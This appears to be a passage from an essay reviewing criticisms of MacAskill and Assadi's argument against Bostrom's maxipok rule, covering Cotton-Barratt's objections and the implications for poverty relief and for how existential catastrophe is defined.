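Commenting on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that we should judge it by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules the same people might use. He thinks the paper refutes only what he calls strong maxipok, the claim that nearly everyone pursuing the impartial good should be guided by the rule. Before giving up the rule of thumb, he would want practical advice on finding better projects and an argument that pursuing them would do more good on average. This is a fair criticism. The world-government case shows that maxipok can go wrong, but MacAskill and Assadi don't estimate how much a grant for, say, treaties that expire would achieve.

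Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most of the arrangements that could permanently keep us from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those arrangements would then count as existential catastrophes themselves, so a donor following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a good civilisation and a bad one. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much humanity must lose for the loss to count as "drastic". If a permanent loss of half the future's value counted as a catastrophe, maxipok and the rival view would recommend many of the same projects.

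Another commenter argues that dividing up the universe could support Dichotomy. If vast numbers of groups settle space, the good and bad ones will average out, and most surviving futures will have about the same total value. Humanity's survival until the division would then matter most. But the averaging works only if the groups develop independently. If they all descend from a few countries or AI systems, the same early mistake could affect nearly all of them.

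Other objections are practical. One commenter thinks maxipok is easier for governments to agree on, because China, Russia and the United States might all promise not to end the world but could hardly agree on which values to make permanent. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's newsletter version complains that the debate assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when we don't even know whether to slow AI down or press on and solve alignment before somebody less careful builds it. That is at least as much of a problem for grants like T, since it is surely harder to predict which institutions would still do good in a thousand years.

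### What the criticism does for poverty relief

MacAskill and Assadi deny that existential risk is all that matters, but their argument against maxipok mostly strengthens the case for other long-term projects, not for aid such as bed nets. In the table, A adds 2 units, T adds 2.7 and aid adds 1. If the future is worth a million units instead of 100, A adds 20,000 and T adds 27,000, because each increases the future's value by a fixed share. Aid still adds 1, because it helps particular people once.

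Aid can compete with reducing existential risk only if some of its effects last. Saving children or making a country richer sooner might change nothing in the long run if that country would have caught up anyway. Grants that help a poor country build honest courts, or give it a say in how the world governs AI, are more likely to have lasting effects. So is a trust that pays everyone a share of AI profits, if its rules become permanent. With 10^16 future lives, making the future better by one part in a billion would do as much good as saving ten million lives, while the nets save a thousand. But aid's long-run effects could just as easily be harmful.

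A donor who accepts this criticism may have reason to move money from AI safety to democratic institutions, but little reason to move it to mosquito nets. To justify funding nets, she has to give weight to the people they help now, whether or not that help changes the course of history.

### An OK world with destitute people in it

By Bostrom's test, state 1 of the grant example is OK whichever grant the donor makes, and would still be OK if the 811 million people now in extreme poverty stayed poor all their lives. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for defining existential catastrophe so narrowly that disasters that cause mass suffering but that humanity survives fall into a lesser category. Under his definition, suffering that permanently ruined the future would be an existential catastrophe, but a century of famine followed by recovery would not.

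Poverty could even last for ever in an OK world. In the world of ten people, total welfare without aid or a catastrophe is 602 units, compared with 800 if everyone lived as well as the seven secure people. If every generation was like this, with one child dying at the age of two, the future would lose about a quarter of its potential value. That is far less than the nine-tenths that Cotton-Barratt has in mind, so the future would still count as OK.

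MacAskill and Assadi would count the missing 198 units as a loss. But if the donor measures value by total welfare, she could make up for it equally well by giving each of the seven secure people another 28 good years. Neither approach gives special weight to the worst off.

A commenter in *Is existential risk a useless category?* answers a similar complaint that a harm can be negligible compared with the difference between disaster and utopia, but not in absolute terms. That is a reasonable defence of utilitarians, who do count the child's death, but maxipok gives that death no weight unless it affects the risk of catastrophe.

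A better defence is that Bostrom's rule covers only the impartial good. Beckstead likewise says that discussions of this kind leave out considerations of justice. A donor could therefore follow maxipok with the money she gives impartially and still think she owes something to the child, though she would need another principle to decide how much.
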